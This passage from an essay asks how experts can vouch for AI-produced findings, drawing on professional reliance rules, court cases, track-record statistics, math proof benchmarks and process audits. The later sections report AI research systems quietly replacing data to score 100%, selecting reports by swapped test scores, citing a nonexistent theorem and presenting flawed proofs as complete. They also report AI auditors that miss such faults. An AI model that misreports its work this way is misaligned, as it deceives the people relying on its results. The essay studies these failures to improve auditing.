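Actuaries have a rule that deals with models directly. An actuary who sets premiums for hurricane insurance will often use a catastrophe model that a specialist firm built and will not fully disclose. In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 covers this case. If an actuary relies on someone else's model and has only a limited ability to get information about it or to understand its workings, the actuary should disclose the extent of that reliance. The actuary should also make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of:

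- what its developers originally intended it for;
- how it operates in general;
- what its results are most sensitive to and depend on;
- its main strengths and limitations.

This rule is the easiest of the professional rules here to apply to an AI system. The toxicologists could find out what the developers built the system for and roughly how a neural network works. They could change the inputs and see how much the answer changes. They could also ask which kinds of compound the system got wrong in testing.

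It may be too easy, however. The actuary has to make a reasonable attempt at understanding, and a reasonable attempt can fail. That matters less with a hurricane model, because engineers and meteorologists at the firm understand the parts the actuary doesn't, and a regulator can question them. But nobody at the toxicology system's developer understands how the system reached its answer about this compound. An actuary who wrote "I relied on a vendor's model and have limited knowledge of its workings" would be telling the truth in both cases, but readers would probably assume that someone at the vendor understood the model.

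Actuaries and auditors also differ in what they tell readers. An actuary discloses relying on someone else's work, while an auditor normally doesn't mention it and takes full responsibility. Not mentioning it is reasonable if the auditor has tested the expert's work, because readers then lose little by not knowing who did it. A panel that could not test the work would mislead readers if it didn't disclose its reliance.

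### Engineers and responsible charge

Engineers have the strictest rule. Licensed engineers in the United States stamp drawings with a seal, and state boards can discipline them for sealing work that was not done under their "responsible charge". The model law that many states draw on defines this as direct control and personal supervision. Under the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer may sign for the coordination of a whole project only if each technical part carries the seal of the qualified engineer who prepared it.

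Florida's rules are unusually specific about what being in responsible charge means. Engineers must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt that they were proficient and involved. They must show that they made the decisions and knew enough about the project to make them, but they need not defend them against attack as they would in court. This is close to the strong view of answerability, though it covers decisions and not every calculation. An engineer who wants to adopt another engineer's sealed work must be able to produce evidence of having recreated all of it. Reading the plans and finding nothing wrong is not enough, although the engineer does not have to redo the drawings.

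The NSPE's ethics board has applied the same principle to AI. In Case 24-02, an engineer used AI drafting tools to produce design documents for a groundwater project and gave the documents only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions, and the documents lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board objected that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not consider using the tools unethical in itself.

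The engineers' rule seems sensible for a design, because an engineer can recalculate the load on a beam whoever drew it, compare the drawing with the building code and send it back. An AI draft is much like a draft from a junior colleague, except that the junior could explain why the safety valve was missing. The toxicologists' finding is different because it arrives complete, and they can't recreate the work that led to it. Under the engineers' rule they could not sign it, and disclosing the problem wouldn't help, because an engineer cannot make up for a lack of responsible charge with a note beside the seal.

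One can object that such a rule works for engineers because someone competent to design a bridge usually exists. If one engineer refuses to sign, another must do the work. But if no one can check the toxicology system's finding, a strict rule would mean that no one signs, however accurate the system is. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else could support a signature.

### Experts who speak for an absent analyst

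American criminal courts have had to decide how far one expert can stand in for another. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, which normally means the right to cross-examine them. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a laboratory analyst had certified that a driver's blood contained far more alcohol than the law allowed. By the trial, the laboratory had put the analyst on unpaid leave, and the prosecution called a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures but had neither done nor watched the test. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this violated the driver's rights, because the colleague could not describe what the analyst had done, and cross-examining him could not expose the analyst's lapses or lies. The prosecution could have avoided the problem by having the colleague retest the blood and testify about his own result.

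New Mexico's highest court had reasoned that the analyst merely copied a number from a machine, so the machine was the real accuser. The US Supreme Court answered that he had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken and that he had followed the proper steps. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the prosecution had not tried to introduce a machine's raw output alone. The Court therefore did not decide how to treat such evidence.

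In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert presented borrowed results as his own opinion. An analyst at a state laboratory had tested seized drugs and then left her job. Another analyst, who had taken no part in the tests, read her notes and report and told the jury his "independent opinion" of what the drugs were. The Supreme Court reasoned that her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the jury was in effect being asked to accept them as true. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the Sixth Amendment covered her statements.

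Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it to the jury, and that most have decided the expert may not. Federal rules otherwise let experts rely on material that the jury may not hear if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. The committee postponed any change to the rules until the question is clearer.

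The Court's reasoning in *Smith* applies well beyond criminal trials, although these cases protect people accused of crimes and a learned society owes its readers no such protection. If the toxicologists announced their "independent opinion" that the compound is safe, based only on the system's output, they would be asking doctors to believe the output. Their expertise would make the opinion sound better supported than it was.

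### Proposed Rule 707

An American expert witness who uses an AI tool must already show that it is reliable, because Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. But someone might present AI output without an expert, which the rule doesn't cover. Furman's example is a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standards as an expert's testimony.

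The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department later predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a 13-page letter, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others worried that the rule would cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage, or that poorer litigants could not afford the experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

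After reading the comments, the committee rewrote the draft so that an expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain a system's results, judges should usually find that the party offering them has not shown the method to be reliable. That party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and show, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Judges would also consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, and whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it.

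Under this draft, the toxicologists would need evidence that outsiders had measured a low error rate on similar compounds. No such evidence would exist for a compound from a new chemical class, so a judge would probably exclude the output.

The draft is not law and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technology experts before going further, and in June the committee above it agreed to take no action yet. At that point, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The experts met the committee on 15 October and struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching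 toward mothballing" the project.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes another way to close the gap. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Courts could still admit some of these statements, as they do with some human hearsay. Furman's committee had thought hearsay the wrong model, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal at least addresses the risk that a jury will convict because of a chatbot's verdict that an officer only relays.

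Human experts who sign AI-written reports are also causing trouble. In a Texas lawsuit over a fatal 2020 explosion, 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that he had to produce about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". Opposing counsel told the jury that AI had written 90% of the report he signed. The jury awarded $61.5 million and assigned 30% of the fault to 3M, although it is impossible to say how much the chat history contributed. In a federal case in Connecticut, a magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's prompts, reasoning that an expert's methods are open to examination. That order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

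### The Surgisphere papers

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals. It reported that those who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug many doctors were trying against the virus, were more likely to die. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of a large international trial. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company in Chicago whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published another study from the same database three weeks earlier.

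Outside researchers soon noticed problems. The *Lancet* paper reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by then, and hospitals contacted by *The Guardian* said they had never heard of the database. Desai's three co-authors had not seen the raw data. They asked outside reviewers to examine it, but Surgisphere cited confidentiality and refused to hand over the full dataset, its contracts with hospitals or the full audit report. On 4 June the three retracted the paper, writing that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". The other paper's authors retracted it the same day.

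The co-authors were experienced researchers who could question the statistics and the medicine, but they had no evidence that the patients existed. The paper named the company Surgisphere as its data source, so readers knew whom the co-authors were relying on. Readers did not know that three of the co-authors had never looked at the data. The lead author, Mandeep Mehra of Harvard, later apologised for not having done enough to make sure that the data source was appropriate.

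*The Lancet* changed its rules that September. More than one author must now state that they have directly accessed and verified the data, and when academics work with a company, at least one of those authors must be an academic. For studies of very large datasets, the editors also look for a reviewer who knows that kind of data.

These rules would have caught Surgisphere, because someone could have checked the data by calling a few hospitals. They would help the toxicologists less, because two members of the panel could verify every measurement that went into the AI system and still not know whether its conclusion was right.

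### What an AI source can and cannot satisfy

The professions differ a good deal, but most of their rules come down to four conditions. Signatories should assess the source, understand the work well enough to question it, tell readers about the reliance and keep the power to refuse. (Auditors are the exception on telling readers.)

An AI system can do well on the competence part of the first condition. An auditor who hires a petroleum engineer has to rely on a licence, a reputation and perhaps some past work, whereas a panel can test an AI system on a thousand compounds in a day. The panel should test the same version that produced the finding. Objectivity is harder to establish. The system's developer might own shares in the manufacturer, and the 3M engineer's prompts suggest how easily a user can ask for a particular answer. The panel would need to know who ran the system and what they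 asked it.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A panel can test an AI system in ways it could not test a person, for example by running it again on the same compound with one measurement changed and no memory of its first answer. This can reveal that an answer is unstable, but a stable answer may still be wrong. The toxicologists can gain the basic understanding that actuaries need, but they cannot judge whether the method is reasonable, as auditors must, or have the command of the decisions that engineers need.

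Disclosure is entirely within the panel's control and easy to do, so it proves little. Only the actuaries' rule gives it much weight.

A panel seems able to keep the power to refuse just as easily, since nobody can force it to sign, but a signatory also needs evidence that could give it a reason to refuse. The auditor compares the engineer's estimate of the reserves with other evidence, such as what the field has produced so far, and questions the estimate if the two disagree. Mehra and his colleagues could have refused to sign at any time, but they saw a reason to only after outsiders had examined the paper. If the toxicologists have no evidence about the compound apart from the system's output, they would sign a wrong finding as readily as a right one.

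## How much can a track record support?

The toxicologists may have no evidence about the compound except the system's output, but they can collect much evidence about the system. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. Suppose laboratories have tested 40 of the system's earlier findings and 38 were correct. The panel wants to know how likely the next finding is to be correct.

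### From 40 findings to the next one

The simplest calculation goes as follows:

1. Let p be the proportion of such findings that the system gets right in the long run. Before looking at the record, the panel treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.
2. For any given p, the probability of getting 38 findings right and two wrong, in a particular order, is p³⁸(1 − p)². This is tiny if p is 50% and largest if p is 95%.
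3. The panel multiplies the prior by this quantity and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average value of p is then 39/42, or about 93%.

Laplace's rule of succession gives an expected success rate of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for a record of s correct findings out of n. The result is slightly less than the raw 95% because its uniform prior has the same effect as adding one correct and one incorrect finding to the record.

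The panel can also work out that p has a 95% chance of lying between 83.5% and 98.5%. A longer record narrows this range. If the system had been right about 190 of 200 compounds, the range would be about 91% to 97%.

A 93% success rate is less reassuring for a panel that signs often. If the panel signed the next ten findings, the chance that all ten were correct would be only 51%. To expect a success rate of 99%, it would need a record of 98 findings without an error.

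All these figures are based on the assumption that the next finding is like the 40 that the laboratories tested, as if all 41 were drawn at random from the same pool, but in practice it often isn't.

### The reference-class problem

The next finding may be harder. Suppose the system has produced 1,000 findings, mostly about familiar kinds of compound, and people eventually learned the truth about all of them:

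| Kind of compound | Findings | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 793 | 785 | 99% |
| From a new chemical class | 207 | 145 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

If the panel's compound comes from a new chemical class, there is a 30% chance that the finding is wrong, more than four times the estimate from the overall record. The panel would struggle to discover this from 40 findings, because only about eight would involve new classes. If the system got six of those eight right, the rule of succession would give a 70% chance that its next finding on a new class is right, but the 95% range would run from 40% to 93%.

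Chemical class is only one way to sort the findings. They could also be sorted by whether the compound resembles known liver toxins, or by which laboratory produced the data. The system could have a different success rate for each group, and the panel has to decide which rate applies to this compound. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrower class is usually more relevant but has a shorter record, and the narrowest class contains only this compound and has no record. No formula settles the choice, but the toxicologists' expertise helps because they know which differences between compounds tend to matter, even if they can't follow the system's reasoning.

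How hard people would find a finding may be the wrong measure for sorting findings. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. After its second round, in June 2026, Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said it was unclear whether the problems that no system solved were harder than the others. She told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that they tended to be "further away" from the existing literature. If toxicology is similar, the panel should ask how much has been published about compounds like this one.

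The laboratories may also have tested the 40 findings because they were easy to test. A laboratory can look for liver damage within months, but not for a cancer that takes twenty years to develop. Researchers select cases this way for good reasons. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark for automatic proof checkers from AI solutions that mathematicians had refereed, and keeps only those the referees agreed on. A benchmark needs definite answers, but a checker that does very well on this one might do badly on the proofs the referees disagreed about.

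Selection can also make a record look worse than it should. Before the second round of First Proof, the organisers tested candidate problems on several AI models, and those models solved none of the ten problems used in the round. A system's score on these problems therefore probably understates how well it would do on everyday lemmas. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests language models on randomly sampled conjectures, and the panel could also choose at random which findings to send to a laboratory.

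The developer may also have replaced the model since the laboratories did their tests. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on the first round's problems in February, while it was still in training. The model solved two at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more within days. A newer version is often better on average, but it could be worse on one kind of compound. The panel could run the new version on the 40 old compounds, but if the laboratories had since published their results, the model might have learned the answers in training.

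### Sources that know when they may be wrong

The panel would have less need to find the right reference class if the system attached a reliable probability to each finding. If the system is calibrated, nine in ten of the findings it rates at 90% are correct. Statisticians often score such probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the finding is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A finding rated at 90% scores 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is not. Assigning 50% to every finding gives a score of 0.25.

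Suppose three systems each produce the same 1,000 findings as before, with the same 70 errors, but assign them different levels of confidence. For each system, the panel signs the 793 findings with the highest confidence, choosing at random among ties.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Errors among the 793 signed |
|---|---|---|
| 93% for every finding | 0.065 | about 56 |
| 99% for familiar compounds, 70% for new classes | 0.051 | 8 |
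| 99% for every finding | 0.069 | about 56 |

The first system is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the panel decide which findings to sign. The second is equally accurate and also calibrated, and the panel can sign its 99% findings and send the rest to a laboratory. The Brier scores differ less than one might expect, so a panel should look at both the overall score and how often claims at each confidence level came true.

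Calibration does not entirely remove the reference-class problem. Claims that a system makes with 90% confidence might be right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time for new chemical classes. The panel would still have to check the system's calibration on the class it cares about.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is about as good a source as a signatory could hope for. When it predicts a protein's shape, it gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. Its public database labels scores above 90 as very high and scores below 50 as very low. Low scores are useful too, since they often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape.

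AlphaFold also has a record on blind tests, from a contest called CASP. Teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 out of 100 for accuracy, and scientists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experiment. The program could not have seen the answers, and nobody could have chosen the easy cases afterwards.

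AlphaFold still gives high confidence scores to some wrong predictions. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data in 2023 and found that even some with very high confidence scores differed from the data in both overall shape and local detail. They recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses. A biologist who needs the exact shape of the pocket where a drug binds would therefore be unwise to rely on the confidence score alone.

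The record also covers a very small part of what scientists use. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, laboratories had determined about 170,000 structures by 2020, while AlphaFold had predicted over 200 million by 2024, more than 1,000 times as many. Scientists mostly use these predictions without testing them. In drug discovery, for example, they use a predicted structure to generate candidate molecules, then test selected molecules in the laboratory, but not the structure itself. If a molecule fails, that doesn't necessarily show whether the structure was wrong.

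The same paper argues that standard validation cannot establish AlphaFold's reliability on previously unknown structures. This seems too strong, since the blind tests used structures that were not available to the program. But laboratories cannot feasibly determine the structure of every protein, so the record covers only proteins whose structures they could determine. The argument is stronger for proteins that differ from these in ways that affect reliability.

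### First Proof

AI systems had a much weaker record in research mathematics at the start of 2026. *First Proof* (2026) set out ten research questions that its eleven organisers had answered but not published the answers to. They posted the answers online in encrypted form and gave everyone about a week to try the problems. When the organisers tested publicly available models, the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). A proof nearly identical to one of those two already existed. Treating each confident proof as a claim of 100% certainty gives a Brier score of 0.8, far worse than saying 50% every time.

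OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Within a week, OpenAI withdrew that judgement about problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, leaving five. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, experts had found by March that five of OpenAI's proofs and six by Google DeepMind's system Aletheia appeared to be correct, although they disagreed about one of Aletheia's six.

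Being right about five proofs out of six is not bad for claims of "a high chance", but much of this judgement came from people. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented on them, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The company admitted that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be. The record therefore reflects the combined work of the model, OpenAI's staff and the experts they consulted, and would be a poor guide to an answer from the model alone. It is also very short, and five correct proofs out of ten give a 95% range of 23% to 77% for the success rate.

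The organisers tightened the rules for the second round. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that they ran all the systems themselves, with no human help, and recruited 30 experts to referee the anonymised solutions, with at least two reading each one. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if a referee was so confident that an expert could fix it that they saw no need to check the correction.

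The third round, in October, worked in much the same way, except that a solution could score anywhere from −1 to 1, and a system that gave no answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores of all five systems, some of which appear below.

| Round | System | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| February | Public models, tested by the organisers | 2 |
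| February | OpenAI's internal model, with some human help | 5 (first claimed as 6) |
| February | Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 6 (one disputed) |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 (one more lost to a technical fault) |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 |

ProofCouncil is a program by academics, mainly in Zurich, that uses models from several companies to work on and criticise a proof. Its best result, nine out of ten, still gives a 95% range from 59% to 98%. The trend is clearer than any single success rate because the ranges for individual systems are very wide and the problems changed a lot between rounds.

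Even the counts depend on decisions about what to include. First Proof (2026) announced in October that ProofCouncil had answered two more problems correctly than in June. This matches the June verdicts only if one credits ProofCouncil with a problem it failed to answer because of server errors. *ProofCouncil* (2026) leaves that problem out when it compares the systems, and so reports four correct out of nine for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. A panel that sees a success rate in a developer's brochure should ask about such choices.

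The June reports also describe how the systems presented their failures. On a geometry problem, ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. On another problem, it presented a proof as complete even though the central step relied on a misquoted result. The referees thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the solutions often covered routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A panel should therefore be wary of treating a long, careful-looking argument as a sign that the system is likely to be right.

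The organisers introduced negative scores in October to discourage wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting an answer raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. A panel that wanted only answers with at least a 95% chance of being correct would have to penalise a wrong answer 19 times as heavily as it rewarded a right one.

It is hard to tell how well the systems judge whether their own proofs are correct. Anthropic's entry, Siege, gave no answer to five problems and got three of the other five right. At least one other system solved each problem that Siege skipped, but Siege might well have got them wrong. Entrants submit proofs without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a proper Brier score from the results. A test that required both would be more useful to a signatory than another ranking by accuracy.

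### When the answer key is wrong

The reliability of a track record also depends on how accurately people mark the answers. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, and his colleagues tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. They first marked GPT-6 Astra right on nearly 90%. When they gave it their own solutions to compare, it pointed out subtle errors in some of them. After a review, they raised its score to 49 out of 50, as unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports.

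By the rule of succession, 49 out of 50 gives an expected success rate of 96%. But the corrected score could be slightly too high. Disagreement between the model and the physicists prompted the review, so nobody would have had a reason to recheck a problem on which both made the same mistake. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), the problems called for known methods and had checkable answers, and the result does not show that the model can choose a worthwhile problem or notice when to change direction.

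### Running out of findings to check

A track record requires findings that somebody eventually learns are true or false, and these may become scarce. A mathematician has to solve each First Proof problem and then keep the solution private. The solutions also have to be short, at most five pages in the first round and twelve in the third, whereas OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof ran to 1,147 pages. Success on problems that people can solve in twelve pages is some evidence about much longer proofs, but those clearly belong to a different reference class.

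Raju does not plan to set another physics test. He says the contributors have already submitted the hardest well-defined calculations they could. Physicists can still give AI systems open questions, but he doesn't regard that as an evaluation. The panel could face the same difficulty if the system built an excellent record by outperforming toxicologists on every compound they understood, since those are the compounds for which it is least needed.

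In other cases, the correct answer becomes known too late. If the panel wants to know whether a compound causes cancer after twenty years, a record based on actual patients would describe a twenty-year-old version of the system. The panel could test the current version on drugs that doctors began prescribing twenty years ago, but the outcomes are probably in the medical literature, and so perhaps in the system's training data. Unpublished results from old trials would make a better test, if manufacturers would share them. The panel could also use early signs of harm, such as changes in cells, but the record would then show how well the system predicts those signs, not whether the signs predict cancer.

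Sometimes only another AI system can judge the findings within a reasonable time. A lenient judge can make the system look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts all its correct findings and half of its incorrect ones. The record will show a success rate of 90%. If the judge makes all the same mistakes as the system, the record will show 100%.

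*QEDBench* (2026) found that several AI judges gave university-level proofs higher marks than human experts did. The most generous, Llama 4 Maverick, added 0.36 on average, on a scale where the experts gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91. Newer models may well be stricter. A judge can also reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a wrong proof from the first round of First Proof in which the fatal error was so well hidden that an AI checker was likely to object to a harmless assumption instead. To test whether the checker could find the real error, the researchers had to state that assumption explicitly and remove a second proof that depended on the first.

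If people can check some of the judge's verdicts, they can estimate how lenient it is and adjust the track record to account for that. In the example above, they would find that half of the incorrect findings had passed, and could correct the 90% figure to 80%. But this works only for findings that people can check, and the judge may be more lenient on the others. If nobody can check any findings of the kind the panel is signing, the panel knows only how often two AI systems agree.

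## What does auditing the process establish?

Even if the toxicologists cannot build a useful track record for compounds like theirs, they can commission a process audit of this finding. The auditors don't have to understand why the system gave its answer. They may discover a mistake that makes the finding worthless. If they discover nothing, it is less clear what the panel has learned.

### What an auditor would examine

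| Item | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from, and whether test cases were also in the training data | Invented or altered measurements; high scores that come from memory |
| The code, run again from the start | Bugs; reported numbers that the code does not produce |
| Complete logs of the work | Skipped steps, swapped data and dropped results that the report omits |
| The number of attempts | Lucky results presented as if they were the only ones |
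| The choice of benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and metric (the measure of success) | Easy tests and flattering measures |
| The version and settings of the model | Evidence about one model used to support another model's answer |
| Replication by an independent team | Mistakes peculiar to the original team, its data or its equipment |

The first item includes leakage, which occurs when information from the test cases gets into a model's training and inflates its score. Checking where the data came from is less technical, but three of the four people who signed the *Lancet* paper on Surgisphere's data had not done it.

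*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) divides a scientific auditor's work into checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data. The code can be correct while the report gives a number the code never produced. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit of papers written by five AI research systems. For one of them, The AI Scientist v2, the audit confirmed only 5 of 12 reported scores. This comparison needs some caution because it comes from the developers of a competing system, which passed the same check perfectly. A failure to reproduce a score also doesn't always mean the score was wrong. For another system, some failures occurred because files were missing or its scoring program differed slightly from the standard one.

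Code can also run without errors but not carry out the intended experiment. *Beyond Execution* (2026), which tested AI systems on 30 reproduction tasks, found that the most common hidden failure was incomplete execution, followed by undisclosed changes to the protocol. An auditor who checked only that the program finished would miss both.

Complete logs would help auditors. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a record of AI use should include the model's version and settings, the prompts, the interactions, the outputs and any changes people made afterwards. Such a record usually won't allow an exact repeat, because the same prompt can produce different outputs, but an auditor can rerun the system to see how often the answer changes. The organisation of the logs also matters. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted errors in claims from three research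 systems, and AI auditors did better with DiscoveryAgent's records, which were more structured, than with those of the other two systems. Auditors should be wary of a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what determined its answer.

Replication comes closest to independent verification. Rerunning the same code repeats any mistakes in it, so a second team of toxicologists would ideally collect its own measurements and train its own model. If it used another company's model instead, the two models might still share errors. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that their hypotheses were similar. The experiment didn't test for shared errors, but models that produce similar hypotheses could plausibly miss the same problems.

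### Counting the attempts

Scientists often call a result statistically significant if they would get one at least as striking no more than 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. Suppose an AI system tests whether each of 200 chemicals protects against liver disease, and none of them does. In statistical terms, all 200 null hypotheses are true. The expected number of "discoveries" is:

200 × 0.05 = 10

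If a system runs 200 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each at the 5% significance level, the expected number of false positives is ten, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%. The system could then write ten papers with real data and correct code, and a reader who saw only one of them could not tell that its result was a fluke.

An auditor who knew about all 200 tests would see that ten positive results is the number expected by chance. If 40 had been positive, chance would account for only about ten of them, and most of the others would probably be real (though the auditor couldn't tell which). The developers could also have set a stricter threshold of 0.025% (5% divided by 200), which would reduce the expected number of false discoveries to 0.05. But they would then be more likely to miss a chemical that works.

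The same problem can arise with a single compound. Suppose the compound is unsafe, and each run of the system has an independent 10% chance of rating it safe. If the developers run the system ten times and report only a favourable answer, the chance that they get at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The number of attempts matters much less when a reliable check follows. A proof that Lean accepts is no worse because the model failed at thousands of other problems, as OpenAI's model did before the release of the 722 manuscripts. If only a fallible reviewer checks the proofs, more attempts mean more chances for a wrong proof to be accepted.

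Auditors can count only the attempts they know about. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for blind review, report the acceptances and never disclose the rest. Bisht and colleagues suggest a central repository where developers would have to record every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. Anyone could then count the 190 failures as well as the ten successes. A developer could still test first and register only the successes, so an auditor would need to compare the dates in the repository with those in the logs.

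### How many faults does an audit find?

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether AI research systems commit such faults and whether an auditor would notice. They gave two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an invented task, which was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. Because the task was new, the systems could not have found the answers online. The researchers looked for four faults:

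- **Poor choice of benchmark.** Each system had to pick four benchmarks from a list of 20. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it picked the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty until the researchers showed it the best previous scores. After that, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level.
- **Leakage.** The researchers mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest method should not have scored much above 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the test labels during training. But The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of 20 runs, in which it had replaced the data or used only part of them. The resulting papers did not always disclose this.
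- **Misuse of metrics.** The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately chose a flattering metric. Agent Laboratory's choice depended largely on which one the instructions listed first.
- **Selective reporting.** The researchers gave each system five candidate experiments and swapped the final test scores, so that the candidate with the worst results at earlier stages now had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 selected that candidate 49% of the time, whereas before the swap it had never done so. This resembles running 200 tests and reporting the luckiest.

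The researchers then used another AI model as an auditor. For each fault, it examined 200 projects, half of which contained the fault. Some faults rarely or never occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them. The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code as well. A version published in October, *The more you automate, the less you see* (2026), adds a fifth fault, dataset fabrication, and reports accuracies of 53.7% and 81.5%.

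The logs and code clearly helped, but even with them the auditor made many mistakes. In the 2025 experiment, it caught 78.3% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. Suppose a journal used it to check 1,000 projects for one kind of fault, and 100 of them had it:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with the fault | 78 | 22 |
| Projects without it | 270 | 630 |

About 3% of the 652 projects that passed would have the fault, compared with 10% of all the projects. That is a useful reduction, but more than three-quarters of the flagged projects would not have the fault, and somebody would have to examine them. If half of all the projects had the fault, about 24% of those that passed would have it.

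Deciding whether a flag is right can also be difficult. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reviews 20 of the flags its tool raised on correct code. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its description, and others to contradictions in the benchmark's instructions.

Luo and colleagues warn that their auditor had instructions tailored to particular faults, so it may miss others, especially any that leave no trace in the logs and code. Newer models may make better auditors, and newer research systems may have different faults. But a better auditor would still struggle with the paper alone, because the paper may show no sign of a failed experiment that the system left out.

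### Why a good process might justify belief

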